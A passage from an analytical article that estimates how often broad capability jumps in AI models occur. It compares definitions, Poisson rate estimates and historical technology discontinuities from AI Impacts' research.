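None of the 11 records after o1 exceeded 3.2 points, but that doesn't show that jumps have stopped. If each record had a 12% chance of exceeding five points, a run of 11 without one would still happen a quarter of the time.

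### The definition matters more than the formula

Averaging over all the rates that the gamma distribution allows, instead of using 0.46, raises the chance calculated from three events only from 37% to 39%. Changing the definition of a broad jump has a much larger effect, as the table shows. Every row covers the same 6.5 years.

| What counts | Events | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year | 90% range for that chance |
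|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual list, plus Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 0.77 | 54% | 30% to 78% |
| GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models | 3 | 0.46 | 37% | 15% to 66% |
| GPT-4 and the reasoning models | 2 | 0.31 | 26% | 8% to 57% |
| Only one of those two | 1 | 0.15 | 14% | 3% to 45% |

The top row uses a loose standard. A release qualifies if it clearly improves on the developer's earlier model in most of the fields tested. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2 both qualify. Several other releases might also qualify if their developers had published as many scores.

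Under a strict standard, only one event counts as a broad jump, but which one depends on the standard. If gains must be fairly even across fields, GPT-4 is the best candidate, because the reasoning models' gains were much larger in mathematics than elsewhere. If the frontier must instead advance much faster than usual, the reasoning models qualify and GPT-4 does not, because its gain was roughly what a year of normal progress would bring.

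GPT-3 is a weak candidate for a broad jump under either strict standard, because it scored below specialised systems on most tests and about as well as expected from the scores of its smaller versions.

Breadth could also include ordinary paid work, which few benchmarks measure well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, although the two named in the title had the highest ECI scores. If a broad jump had to bring models up to that standard, none would have happened so far.

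Under the original definition, it is reasonable to count two broad jumps, GPT-4 and the reasoning models. It is debatable whether GPT-4 was above the trend and whether the reasoning models improved in enough fields. A chance of about one in four per year is therefore a defensible starting point, but the evidence is also consistent with one in twelve or more than one in two.

### Why the rate may not carry over to the future

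The list of events comes from memory, which favors famous releases, and fame doesn't follow the index closely. GLaM's step was 5.0 points in five days, but hardly anyone remembers it as a leap. GPT-3.5 has the largest estimated step, but it became famous only when OpenAI put it into ChatGPT eight months later. A fair count would set a rule first and then apply it to every release, as is done with the five-point threshold for the models after GPT-4. Even that threshold is easier to choose after seeing that two steps are much larger than the others.

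The estimate also depends on treating the reasoning models as one event. Counting o1, R1 and o3 separately would raise the total from three to five and the yearly chance from 37% to 54%. But the Poisson formula assumes independent events, and these three models were trained with similar methods. R1 also scored three points below o1, so it didn't set a frontier record.

Under a fixed threshold, ordinary progress can also qualify as a jump when releases are far apart. At 14 points a year, if no model beats the record for just over four months, the next one needs a five-point step to return to the trend. Five points represented ten months of progress before reasoning models and represent about four now. Measuring the threshold in time ahead of the trend avoids this problem, but a release then needs a much larger step to qualify. To be 0.9 years ahead today, as o1-mini was at the earlier pace,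 a model would have to beat the trend by almost 13 points.

A constant rate of broad jumps is only a convenient assumption, because investment has changed so much. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

Rising spending could make jumps more or less common. It pays for more experiments, any of which might produce the next method as important as reasoning training. But where results improve predictably with spending, they jump only if spending jumps, and spending that grows quickly and steadily leads to fast progress without jumps. The index since 2025 looks more like this fast, steady progress.

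AI systems now also do part of the research. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. If jumps also became twice as frequent, their rate would rise from 0.31 to 0.62 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year would rise from 26% to 46%. However, when the frontier's pace roughly doubled after 2024, records became more frequent but steps the size of o1's did not.

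### Jumps in other technologies

Longer histories of other technologies can show how unusual large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, ships, explosives and chess programs, to learn whether AI was likely to advance abruptly.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called 10 to 100 years of progress at once a moderate discontinuity and more than 100 a large one. They also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier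 trend.

None of the ECI steps comes close to that standard. o1 left the frontier less than four years ahead of even the slowest schedule. Even if the entire 36-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 had come in one day, it would have equalled only about six years of progress at the earlier pace.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that passed its strictest test, for large and robust discontinuities. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons made the most extreme jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

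Each trend averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, and such discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as loose upper bounds for similar technologies.

The two AI trends in the survey had no discontinuity of even ten years. The best chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace found a point four years ahead of trend eye-catching. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people remember as the start of modern AI, was only a few years ahead of trend in image recognition, and the trend before it covered two years. An AI release can evidently become famous as a turning point without coming close to these thresholds.

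Thresholds of 10 and 100 years suit slow-moving technologies with long records better than AI, whose frontier index goes back only to 2021. The share of total progress that came from jumps is a fairer comparison. In trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity, such jumps accounted for 38% of all progress on average, close to the 35% that o1-mini and o1 contributed between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The short window inflates the AI figure, though, because the two models' share will shrink as the index rises.

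The older cases also bear on the dispute about 2024. The pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, after the material YBCO raised the record temperature for superconductors by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, the pace rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, such jumps are normally followed by a steeper slope, as in the separate lines for reasoning models.

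Whether a jump exists can depend on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that captures this reduces the lead to 11 or 13 years. Choosing between a bent line and two separate lines in 2024 is the same kind of problem, with far less data.

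Gradual progress can also produce a real jump when it passes a threshold. Early aircraft became steadily faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When their range reached the required distance of about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record rose about fourfold at once. A model's release is a similar threshold for the public record of AI progress, as it was with GPT-4.
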